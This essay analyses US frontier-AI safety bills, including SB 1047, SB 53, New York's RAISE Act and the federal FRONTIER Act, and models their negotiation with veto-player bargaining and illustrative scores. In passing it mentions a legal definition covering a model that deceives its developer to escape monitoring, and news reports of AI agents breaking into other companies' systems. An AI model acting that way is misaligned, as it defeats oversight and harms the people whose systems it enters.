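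Critics also objected that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino said that Anthropic took these thresholds from California law. But SB 53 uses them to define which risks developers must plan for and report, whereas the draft would use them to limit when the government can intervene, so the same thresholds can strengthen one law and weaken another. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures for its emergency orders, so this objection applies to both proposals.

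Cimino conceded more on preemption, saying that Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that the text was still not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said should be a condition of overriding state laws.

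The draft's inflexibility could make it worse over time. According to Hashim, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. This is why the federal score stays at 45 in the five-year example, while the states' score would have risen. Hashim acknowledged that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. A comparison of duties alone could therefore rate the draft above SB 53, while a forecast that included blocked state laws might rate it below having no federal law.

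### Where the proposals stand

As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the three. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act carried forward its frontier safety provisions. LegiScan's record of the latter bill as of September, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced and lists no later action.

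The Anthropic draft has no sponsor or bill number. On December 1, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic's chief executive had again asked the federal government to adopt his proposals, which had been poorly received outside the company. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that a separate bipartisan effort in the Senate had run into disagreements over how far a safety bill should go, but still considered it the most likely route to a law that year.

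## How can anyone estimate the strongest text that could have passed?

People who can block a bill compare it with what they expect to happen if it fails. What they expect without a law therefore helps determine the attainable text, the strongest version they would all have let through. Political scientists have a simple model for estimating that text. California also provides a test, because Governor Newsom vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another exactly a year later.

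### A legislature and a governor

The model places every possible text on a line according to its strength score. Each person who can block the bill has a preferred point on the line, and likes a text less the further it is from that point in either direction. They accept any text that is at least as close to their preferred point as the no-law outcome is. If they prefer x, the no-law outcome is N, and x is higher than N, the strongest text they accept scores

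2x − N

Suppose laws are scored by strength, and having no law scores 0. The governor would most like a law that scores 20, and the legislator whose vote completes the majority would most like one that scores 35. The governor accepts anything up to 40, since 40 is as far from 20 as 0 is, and by the same reasoning the legislator accepts anything up to 70. The strongest text that could pass scores 40, the lower of the two limits. A sponsor who can force the governor to choose between that text and no law can get a law twice as strong as the governor wants.

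Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out this logic in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their agenda-setter model, an official who wants a large budget makes voters one offer, and if they refuse, the budget reverts to a fallback amount. The further the fallback is below what voters want, the larger the budget they will approve. The next table applies the model to the governor and the legislator.

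| No-law outcome | Governor's limit | Legislator's limit | Attainable text | Gain over no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| 15 | 25 | 55 | 25 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

If the no-law outcome is one point lower, the strongest text that could pass is one point higher, and the possible gain over having no law is two points larger. A sponsor is therefore in the best bargaining position when existing protection is poor. Voluntary safety plans and laws in other states make a governor more comfortable with having no bill, so they reduce what the sponsor can demand.

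George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) extends the reasoning to any number of people who can block a bill. Adding one can lower the limit or leave it unchanged, but never raises it. If a committee chair in the first example prefers 15, the limit falls from 40 to 30. A chair who prefers 25 leaves it at 40, because the governor is harder to satisfy.

### When a veto isn't final

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters get one offer, but a governor who vetoes a bill may get another the next year. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of American presidents, treats some vetoes as bargaining moves to get a more agreeable bill.

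Suppose the governor thinks five years ahead and expects the legislature to send a 20-point bill next year. A veto leaves the state 20 points from the governor's preferred point for one year and at that point for the other four, for a total loss of 20. Signing a bill that is d points too strong means a loss of 5d over the five years. The governor therefore signs only if d is 4 or less, which lowers the limit from 40 to 24. If the governor gives the second bill only an even chance of passing, the expected loss from a veto rises to 60 and the limit to 32. A change in the governor's estimate of the second bill's chances can therefore move the limit by 8 points, even if the first bill and the governor's preferences stay the same.

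A single line also hides what people object to. A governor might veto a modest bill that lets people sue developers and sign a more demanding one that relies on audits. The model is still useful for telling an analyst whom to study and what to ask about them. It can't supply the preferred points, which have to come from evidence like this:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
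| Vote margins | Whether the bill had votes to spare | Legislators may back a bill because they expect a veto |
| Veto messages | That the governor refused one particular text | Governors write them for the public and may leave out their real reasons |
| Counteroffers | A text the governor would probably sign | Negotiators start low, so the true limit is probably higher |
| Laws passed elsewhere | That some legislature and governor accepted a clause | Other places have other politicians and industries |
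| Expert forecasts | How likely a bill is to pass | They rarely cover stronger versions of the same bill |
| Participants' later accounts | Threats and offers that were private at the time | Sponsors want to look realistic, and lobbyists want to look powerful |

### What SB 1047 and SB 53 show

Senator Wiener filed SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee released it with large amendments, several of which Anthropic had suggested. Besides the cuts that Gary Marcus regretted, the amendments limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred. They also exempted people who spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model.

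The amended bill was still much more demanding than SB 53. It kept the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care, and it would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The Assembly passed it 48–16, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30–9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

The bill passed both houses with votes to spare, since it needed only 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Those margins don't show that Wiener could have asked for more, because Newsom was the most reluctant of those who could block the bill, and the votes don't measure what he would have signed. Overriding his veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received, and California legislators haven't overridden a governor for more than four decades.

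The veto message is better evidence, though it contains arguments for both a broader law and a lighter one. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence.

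Newsom later signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and this casts doubt on his objection about size. Perhaps the threshold bothered him less once the duties attached to it were lighter. The veto message may also have left out other concerns. Two weeks before the veto, he had spoken publicly about a "chilling effect" on AI development, especially on open-source developers.

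SB 53 gives a sound lower bound on the strongest text Newsom would have signed in 2025. If SB 53 scores 30, his limit was at least 30. SB 1047 gives a weaker upper bound. Even if it scores 70, his limit may not have been below 70, because he may have vetoed the bill for its design, and an equally strong bill that relied on audits and reporting might have fared better. He may also have expected a bill he liked more to follow, since the veto came with the announcement of the expert group whose report later shaped SB 53.

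Conditions also changed between the two decisions. President Trump revoked the federal reporting rules for AI developers in January 2025, which made having no state law worse and should have raised the limit. The EU's duties for developers began to apply in August 2025. They made having no state law less bad, which should have lowered the limit, but they also made a similar Californian law cheaper to comply with. The experts' report made it politically easier for Newsom to sign something. His refusal in 2024 therefore doesn't establish what he would have refused in 2025.

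### Audits in Illinois

The audit requirement that California dropped in 2025 reappeared in Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in May 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a guide to the June federal draft from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes the draft as raising leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards. Neither California's law nor New York's requires audits of frontier developers, so the auditing law must be the Illinois one, which supports the IAPP column's account of those audits.

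SB 315 shows that a requirement for outside audits can get past an American legislature and governor. It disproves the defense that SB 53 lost its audits because no state would accept them. But the leading AI companies are not based in Illinois, so its legislators had less reason to fear that a strict law would drive away jobs and tax revenue. Developers had also already prepared for the California and New York laws, so the Illinois law added only the cost of the audits.

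The estimate also depends on the date. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes a remarkable shift in the debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with its unprecedented hacking abilities. Illinois legislators voted the following month. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an unusually busy few weeks that included their vote, a White House order on AI security, and the June draft in Congress.

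The Illinois example therefore makes it only modestly more likely that California could have kept its audits in September 2025. Stronger evidence is that a California Assembly committee had approved audits starting in 2030. The first audit would have been more than four years away, well after Governor Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the clause would have been fairly easy for him to accept. AI companies would still have objected to the precedent.

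### Should safety groups have accepted the June draft?

In June 2026, with bargaining still under way, safety groups in Washington had to judge what was attainable. The Great American AI Act draft offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for overriding state laws on AI development. Whether a group had reason to accept the draft depended on whether it thought Congress would ever offer better terms.

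Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, had already argued for a bargain of this kind in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (Leicht). He reasoned that delay weakens people whose main concern is frontier safety. As voters pay more attention to AI, they care most about jobs and children, and politicians respond with laws on those subjects. Clauses on catastrophic risk then become small parts of large bills, and negotiators can drop them without losing many votes. Leicht thought that writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough to win over safety groups, and that they would need something like light testing of models before release.

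The June draft's licensed verifiers came close to that, and Leicht liked it. *The Flood* (Leicht), published the following month, complains that prominent safety groups rejected real gains. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran ads against Representative Trahan that didn't mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht thinks the groups rejected these gains because they believed their position would improve with time, and because they had joined a very broad alliance to defeat an earlier attempt to suspend state AI laws. Their allies included unions and child safety groups, which would never trade state laws for rules on catastrophic risk.

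Opponents of the draft denied that the trade was necessary. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders, accepted that some provisions were worthwhile but argued that Congress could pass them separately at any time. It cited the Senate's 99–1 vote against an earlier ban on state AI laws and Congress's removal of a similar ban from the annual defense bill. More than 130 groups signed the letter, including the service workers' union SEIU, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

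The letter's argument depends on Congress being willing to pass safety duties by themselves, but that record shows only that Congress wouldn't pass preemption by itself. A Republican who wants to override state laws may have no interest in a bill that leaves those laws in place.

The draft would have overridden state laws on developing a model but not on deploying it. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the two can't be cleanly separated. Developers choose the training data and safety techniques, so a state that wants to protect children from a harmful chatbot may have to regulate its development. If ARI is right, the clause would have removed more protection than it appeared to. Bullock took a position between the two camps, calling the draft the best federal framework yet but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption,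 and arguing that Congress should fix it.

The sponsors rewrote the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later and limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill itself addresses. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft but offered to help improve it, now backed the bill, according to a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, another release from her office, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode calling the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Leicht called it "actually worth going for". The sponsor chose these quotations, but two people who had disagreed in June still both preferred the July text.

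The sponsors also lost little support between the June draft and the July bill. Roll Call listed six representatives behind the draft, three from each party. The same six introduced the bill, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They therefore did not require broad preemption in return for their support, although other Republicans might still demand it.

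The groups that held out were right on this point, since better terms arrived within weeks. It is harder to say why. ARI's advertisements may have helped, or Public Knowledge's quieter approach, or the news that summer of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. But the July text is only a bill, and Bullock thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

A rough calculation shows how much the case for waiting depends on each bill's chance of passing. Suppose the June draft would have added 10 points of protection a year for the next five years, or 50 in total. A better bill a year later would have added 20 points a year for the remaining four, or 80 in total. If the June draft was certain to pass, waiting made sense only if the better bill had more than a 62.5% chance. But if the June draft had a 10% chance even with the safety groups' support, it was worth 5 points on average,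 and waiting made sense if the later bill had more than about a 6% chance.

Leicht concedes that the June draft would very likely never have passed, which puts the case much closer to the second calculation. The remaining disagreement is whether rejecting it damaged later bills. Leicht fears that politicians who saw the advertisements will avoid proposing compromises. The evidence so far is slightly against this, though nobody can count the politicians who decided to stay silent. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in September that bipartisan safety bills kept appearing, including one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a kill switch. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced another proposal in November.

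### Did the limit move in September 2026?

The Senate talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar offer a way to check whether stronger federal terms had become attainable. The senators were discussing a duty of care and a power to block releases. Stan reported that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. The June draft's summary contained no power to stop a model, so the terms under discussion had become stronger in about three months.

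On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Gold reported disagreements a day later, and by September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Forecasts by people close to a negotiation are useful evidence, but this one was out of date in less than three weeks.

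The model suggests why stronger proposals didn't produce a law. A federal bill needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses, and in practice 60 votes in the Senate. These were the positions that Roll Call reported in mid-September:

| Who | Power to block | Position |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Veto | Called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had enough power over AI companies |
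| Speaker Mike Johnson | Decides what the House votes on | Said that companies could regulate themselves |
| Senator Thune | Decides what the Senate votes on | Supported the bill he was negotiating but was unsure it would gain traction |
| Senator Cruz | Decides what his committee votes on | Wanted agreement between the parties first |
| Senate Democrats | Can deny a bill 60 votes | Klobuchar was negotiating, while Maria Cantwell opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard |

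Trump and Johnson were content with the no-law outcome, so they had little reason to accept anything stronger, while Cantwell would reject a bill that was too weak. Suppose state laws provide 30 points of protection and a federal bill would override them. A senator who prefers 60 accepts anything from 30 to 90, and a president who prefers 10 accepts anything up to 30. The only score both accept is 30, the level state laws already provide. Whenever the no-law outcome lies between what two blockers want, any change makes one of them worse off.

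The limit rises only if the most reluctant blocker changes position. If an accident persuaded this president to prefer 35, the limit would rise to 40. The incidents of summer 2026 clearly affected the negotiators, but Trump and Johnson were still dismissing the warnings in mid-September. So the negotiators became willing to consider stronger text, but the strongest text that could become law probably changed little, if at all. What politicians say in public may also differ from what they accept in a final deal, so their statements are only moderately strong evidence. Thune's doubt that his own bill would gain traction is stronger evidence, because a sponsor usually has reason to sound confident.

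### Does this baseline excuse every concession?

A sponsor can defend any amendment by saying that the bill would have died without it. This argument is circular if the only evidence is the law that passed. The sponsor is then assuming that any stronger text that could have passed would have passed, so the final law always counts as the strongest attainable text and the measured dilution is always zero.

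A concession was necessary only if someone with the power to block the bill preferred no law to a law with the disputed clause. An analyst should be able to name that person and point to evidence of what they would have done. Trade groups can't vote on or veto a bill, so their opposition matters only if they could have persuaded someone who can.

The removal of SB 53's audits fails this test on the public record. Trade groups opposed the bill, and a committee released it without the audits, but no published document shows that Newsom or legislative leaders would have let the bill die rather than accept them. Such threats are usually private, so the concession may still have been necessary, but Wiener's supporters can't claim to have shown that it was. The rewriting of the June draft is a clearer case. Anyone who had said that the sponsors wouldn't give their support without broad preemption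 would have been proved wrong within two months.

Critics can misuse the baseline too. They can easily claim that a braver sponsor would have won more, which is as hard to disprove as the sponsor's claim that nothing stronger could have passed. They should also have to say who among those able to block the bill would have relented, and why.

A deeper form of the objection is that the people who describe political limits also help create them. If advocates treat a governor's current opinion as fixed, they may never try to change it, so anyone making the estimate should state what they hold constant. The strongest text that could have passed in September 2025 with the same governor and public opinion is a different baseline from what two years of campaigning could have achieved, and a sponsor who had only a few weeks shouldn't be judged by the second.

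### A dated range

Since the evidence is uncertain, a single score for the attainable text would be misleading. A better estimate gives a date, describes several texts, and assigns a probability to each. The next table does this for California in September 2025. The scores are invented, on a scale where having no law scores 0, and the probabilities are rough judgments to show the method.

| Text | Score | Chance that a text at least this strong could have become law |
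|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | 30 | 100% |
| The same, with protection for contractors and reporting of all thefts of model weights | 35 | 60% |
| The July text, with audits from 2030 | 50 | 30% |
| SB 1047 as vetoed | 70 | 5% |

The first outcome is certain because it happened. The second figure is fairly high because the bill had covered contractors from February until September, and nobody who could block it had publicly made removing them a condition for letting it pass. The July text gets 30% because one committee had approved the audits but another apparently removed them, and neither house had voted on them. The last figure is low mainly because of Newsom's veto, but above zero because conditions had since changed.

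If these four texts were the only options, the table gives a 40% chance that SB 53 was already the strongest one that could have passed, in which case it lost nothing attainable. There is a 30% chance that at least the July text could have passed, in which case the law lost at least 40%. The expected loss is about 17%. Another analyst who gave the audits an even chance of passing would get a larger figure, and the two could then discuss the audits' chances rather than whether the law was "watered down".

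The best time to write such a table is before the final vote, when nobody can adjust the probabilities to suit the result. Analysts can revise it later if a participant releases a memo or describes a threat, but they should keep the first version. They should also make a new table for each year. Illinois legislators passed an audit requirement in 2026, and California legislators approved a framework for outside testing a few months later, so a table for September 2026 would give audits a much better chance than 30%.

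## How do the baselines change the verdict on New York's RAISE Act?

Reporters obtained Governor Hochul's counterproposal on the RAISE Act while she was still negotiating, so an analyst can compare the act with her first offer as well as with the four usual baselines. The public record of SB 53 doesn't allow a similar comparison because it doesn't show what Governor Newsom demanded.

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025 (New York State Assembly, 2025), and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27. Both houses passed an amended version on June 12, but it didn't reach Governor Hochul until December 9 (Plural, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, 2025). That week she sent legislators a redline that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. She and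 the legislative leaders reached an agreement by December 19, and she signed the amendments that put the agreement into law on March 27, 2026.

### Signing first and amending later

If a New York governor takes no action on a bill by the end of the year, the bill dies, which is called a pocket veto (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Hochul could also veto the RAISE Act openly, sign it unchanged, or sign it in return for a promise of chapter amendments. Such promises are routine. City & State (2025) counted 713 bills signed and 140 vetoed that year, and reported that most of the high-profile bills she signed on the last day came with changes.

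In her approval memo, Governor Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had agreed with the legislature on what she called clarifications, and was pleased to sign "on the basis of this agreement", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). One of these clarifications removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

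Hochul therefore signed the June text in December even though she had already arranged to replace it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* pointed out that the agreed changes were not yet part of the law in January. The Assembly passed them on March 11, and they became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

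The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after the governor signed it. Read literally, it was in force for eight days, including its release ban, before the amendments postponed the act to January 1, 2027. "The law Hochul signed" can therefore mean either the June text or the very different amended one.

### What each text required

The first two columns of the table follow the bill as introduced (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025)) and as passed (New York State Senate). The last column follows New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), the Assembly's version of the amendments, which agrees with law firms' analyses of the signed act. The column for the counterproposal has gaps because press accounts are its only source. The column for the December agreement is based on the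 sponsors' summary, press reports and the bill that legislators filed in January to carry out the agreement.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Counterproposal, December 2025 | Agreement, December 2025 | Amendments, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
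| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None reported | None | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Not reported | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Maximum fine (first / repeat) | 5% / 15% of training cost | $10 million / $30 million | $1 million / $1 million | $1 million / $3 million | $1 million / $3 million |
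| Supervising office | Attorney General | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but not the June definition of an incident, a loss that the deadline row doesn't show. Under the June text, a developer had to report stolen model weights, unauthorized use or a critical failure of its controls whenever the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of critical harm. The amended law uses SB 53's narrower definition, so a theft or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

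The introduced bill capped fines at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for a repeat. Press accounts usually start the history of the fines later, with the caps of $10 million and $30 million in the bill that legislators passed. For a company that had spent $200 million, the two versions set the same caps. For a company that had spent $2 billion, the original caps would have been $100 million and $300 million, so legislators cut them tenfold before passing the bill, and the governor's amendments cut them tenfold again, to $1 million and $3 million.

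The rewrite also added duties. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart by Gluck, found SB 53 more prescriptive than the June text about what a safety plan must contain. Only SB 53 required a transparency report with each new model. It also set a lower casualty threshold and lacked the June text's clause limiting when a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by someone else. New York's amendments copied SB 53 on all of these points. They also require large developers to file an ownership statement and pay for the new office, neither of which California requires.

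Lawyers who read the same documents disagreed about how much the amendments had changed the bill. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, wrote that the bill's reach was "dampened considerably" by the amendments, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found the core transparency requirements largely intact.

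Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mixes two baselines. It describes the "original law" that Hochul signed in December as having yearly audits and a whistleblower section, which were only in the introduced bill, together with fines of $10 million and $30 million, which were only in the June text. A reader would therefore blame the governor's amendments for removing audits that legislators had dropped six months earlier.

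### A first set of scores

The scores below use the same invented scale, where no frontier law anywhere scores 0 and SB 53 scores 30. SB 53 would still have applied if the RAISE Act had been vetoed, so a veto scores 30. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, contrasts this with privacy, where people in a state without its own law have no rights under another state's. SB 53 puts duties on the companies themselves, so a second state that copies it adds little.

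Each New York text is therefore scored on what it adds to SB 53. The December agreement and the March amendments share a column because their main provisions match.

| Addition to SB 53 | Introduced | Passed | Counterproposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban and duty to install safeguards | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Audits | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblower section | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster or wider incident reporting | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
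| Coverage of developers with little revenue | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher fines | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Enforcement by New York's Attorney General | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New office that can write rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total added | 47 | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Score including SB 53's 30 points | 77 | 60 | 32 | 38 |

The share lost is (60 − 38) / (60 − 30), or 73%, against the June text and 39/47, or 83%, against the introduced text. If the advocates' ideal scores 100, the share lost against it is 62/70, or 89%.

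The attainable text has to be scored as a range. The lower end is the final law, because Hochul signed it. The upper end assumes she would also have accepted the June definition of an incident and the June fines, but not the release ban. Those two provisions add 6 points, bringing the text to 44. On this range, the law lost between nothing and 6/14, or 43%, of what was attainable.

Compared with no New York law, the gain is 8 points. Now suppose an analyst forgot about SB 53. The June text doesn't require transparency reports, so suppose it would score only 45 by itself, while the final law, which contains most of SB 53, would still score 38. The loss from the June text to the final law would be 7/45, or 16%, and the gain over no law would be 38 points. Most of that gain would consist of duties that the same companies already had in California.

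A copy still has some value as insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes both states' laws as prime targets for a federal challenge. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and MultiState suggested that this limit, which SB 53 lacks, could help the act survive in court. If there were a 10% chance that SB 53 fell while the RAISE Act survived, the expected gain would rise to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 38, or 11 points.

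### A second set of scores

Another careful reader could give the release ban little credit, because the developer would be the first to judge whether its own model's risk was "unreasonable", and negligence law already gives it a reason to be careful. The whistleblower section might add almost nothing if Bores was right that state labor law covered the same conduct.

The new office might be worth much more than 3 points. It can write rules to carry out the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements without waiting for the legislature. California gave its own agency no comparable power. The Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it may seek a similar leading role on AI.

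In the second set, the ban is worth 5 points, the whistleblower section 1 and the office 10. Audits stay at 10. Incident reporting is worth 4 points in the two early texts and 2 in the final law, while fines are worth 3 in the early texts and 1 in the final law. Wider coverage is worth 2 points and the Attorney General's role 1. The introduced text then scores 56, the June text 45, the counterproposal 31 and the final law 44. The ideal stays at 100, and the upper estimate of the attainable text is 48.

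| Baseline | Share lost, first scores | Share lost, second scores |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced text | 83% | 46% |
| Passed text | 73% | 7% |
| Advocates' ideal | 89% | 80% |
| Attainable text, upper estimate | 43% | 22% |
| Attainable text, lower estimate | 0% | 0% |
| No New York law | Gain of 8 points | Gain of 14 points |

The act is better than no New York law on both sets, and would be on any set that gave its additions some value, because it takes nothing away from SB 53. Its advantage over the counterproposal is almost as secure, since the agreement shortened the deadline, tripled the fine for repeat violations and created the office. The act falls far short of the ideal on both sets.

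The loss measured against the introduced text is also fairly robust. The office would have to be worth more than 22 points on the second scores to cancel it, more than twice the value of yearly audits.

On the second scores, the final law is only one point weaker than the June text, so the claim that the governor's rewrite left the bill much weaker does not hold. If the office were worth 12 points instead of 10, the final law would be the stronger of the two. The office's value will depend on rules it has yet to apply, since the act takes effect only in January 2027. Those rules are unlikely to bring back the release ban, because the amendments mention reporting and publication requirements, not limits on what a developer may release.

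The choice of scores also changes who is more to blame for weakening the bill. On the first set, the bill lost 17 points in the legislature and 22 in the governor's rewrite. On the second, it lost 11 in the legislature and 1 in the rewrite.

The sponsor's checklist gives a third view. When Bores introduced the bill, he released a memo listing four things AI labs need to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState compared the final law with this list. The introduced text required all four, while the June text and the final law each require only the plan and the disclosures. By this measure, the governor's rewrite removed nothing. The release ban wasn't on the list, although MultiState's analyst had added it as a fifth item when the bill was introduced.

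### How the law could be watered down and go beyond SB 53

The phrase "watered down" in the headline of City & State New York's article on the agreement corresponds to a fall from 60 to 38 on the first set of scores. The sponsors' claim in the same article to have gone beyond SB 53 corresponds to a rise from 30 to 38. Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) agreed with the headline, reporting that the amendments pared back the requirements until they essentially matched California's.

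Besides the higher fine for repeat violations, the sponsors' press release lists the shorter deadline and the new office as additions to California's law, and the act's text includes both. Bores (2026) went further in a February newsletter and called the act the most comprehensive AI transparency and safety law in the country.

That is harder to defend, because California protects whistleblowers and the New York act doesn't. Both laws cover the largest developers, but an employee who works in New York may not be able to rely on California's protection. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law doesn't apply outside California. Three months after the newsletter, Illinois legislators passed a bill with the audits that New York had dropped.

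Groups on opposite sides of the dispute could also both be pleased. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, called the signing a victory over Big Tech. A veto would have left the group without a law. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group whose members had faced the threat of the more demanding June text, welcomed the alignment with California. The Center for Democracy and Technology told Andrews that the two states' laws should be seen as "the starting point, not the finish line", which compares them with an ideal.

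### Was the counterproposal the governor's limit?

In early December, people close to the talks described the counterproposal as final. One told Lapowsky that the message was "Take it or leave it." Three sources told City & State that neither side seemed willing to move (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). A veto looked likely if this was Hochul's last offer, since legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of SB 53.

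The threat was credible. Hochul had by then vetoed about 16% of the bills she had acted on, and she had less than two weeks to decide on this one. But these sources were anonymous, and some plainly disliked the rewrite, so they had a reason to make it sound as harsh as possible.

Within two weeks of making the counterproposal, Hochul signed something stronger, so the counterproposal was not her limit. According to Lapowsky's sources, it went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the group had already told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Hochul could therefore restore some of that language without upsetting the local industry.

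Hochul's limit may also have changed during the talks. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that same week, and when Hochul signed the bill she contrasted her action with the federal government's. A veto might have looked like agreement with Trump. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a super PAC's attack ads had scared Hochul into the rewrite. Her spokesperson said campaign donations do not affect government decisions.

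Governor Hochul compromised on deadlines, repeat fines, supervision and the detail required in safety plans. She did not compromise on the release ban, the revenue threshold, the definition of an incident or the exclusion of smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. One of Lapowsky's sources said that exclusion would let China "off the hook", because the June text was meant to reach companies such as DeepSeek.

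These may have been her real limits, but legislators may also have given up the ban early to win the new office. If she would have accepted the ban, the attainable text is the final law plus the ban. That text gets 53 on the first scores, which means the law lost 15/23, or 65%, of what was attainable.

A low opening offer from the governor distorts the record in the opposite direction from a sponsor's padding, because it removes provisions that the governor can later restore without making a real concession. If Hochul had opened with the terms she eventually signed, the law would be the same, but the sponsors would have had no concessions to announce.

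The distance between the two sides' positions is an equally poor guide to who won, because the result depends on which scores are used. The sponsors recovered 6 of the 28 points between the governor's offer and the June text (21%) on the first set of scores, and 13 of 14 (93%) on the second.

The governor's offer also determined which document the two sides would edit. City & State New York reported that the agreement used the California law as its base, with a handful of strengthening changes. Legislators therefore had to win back each lost provision, whereas the governor would have had to argue for each cut if they had negotiated over the June text. Experiments on first offers mostly concern prices, so they don't measure the advantage of choosing the starting text.

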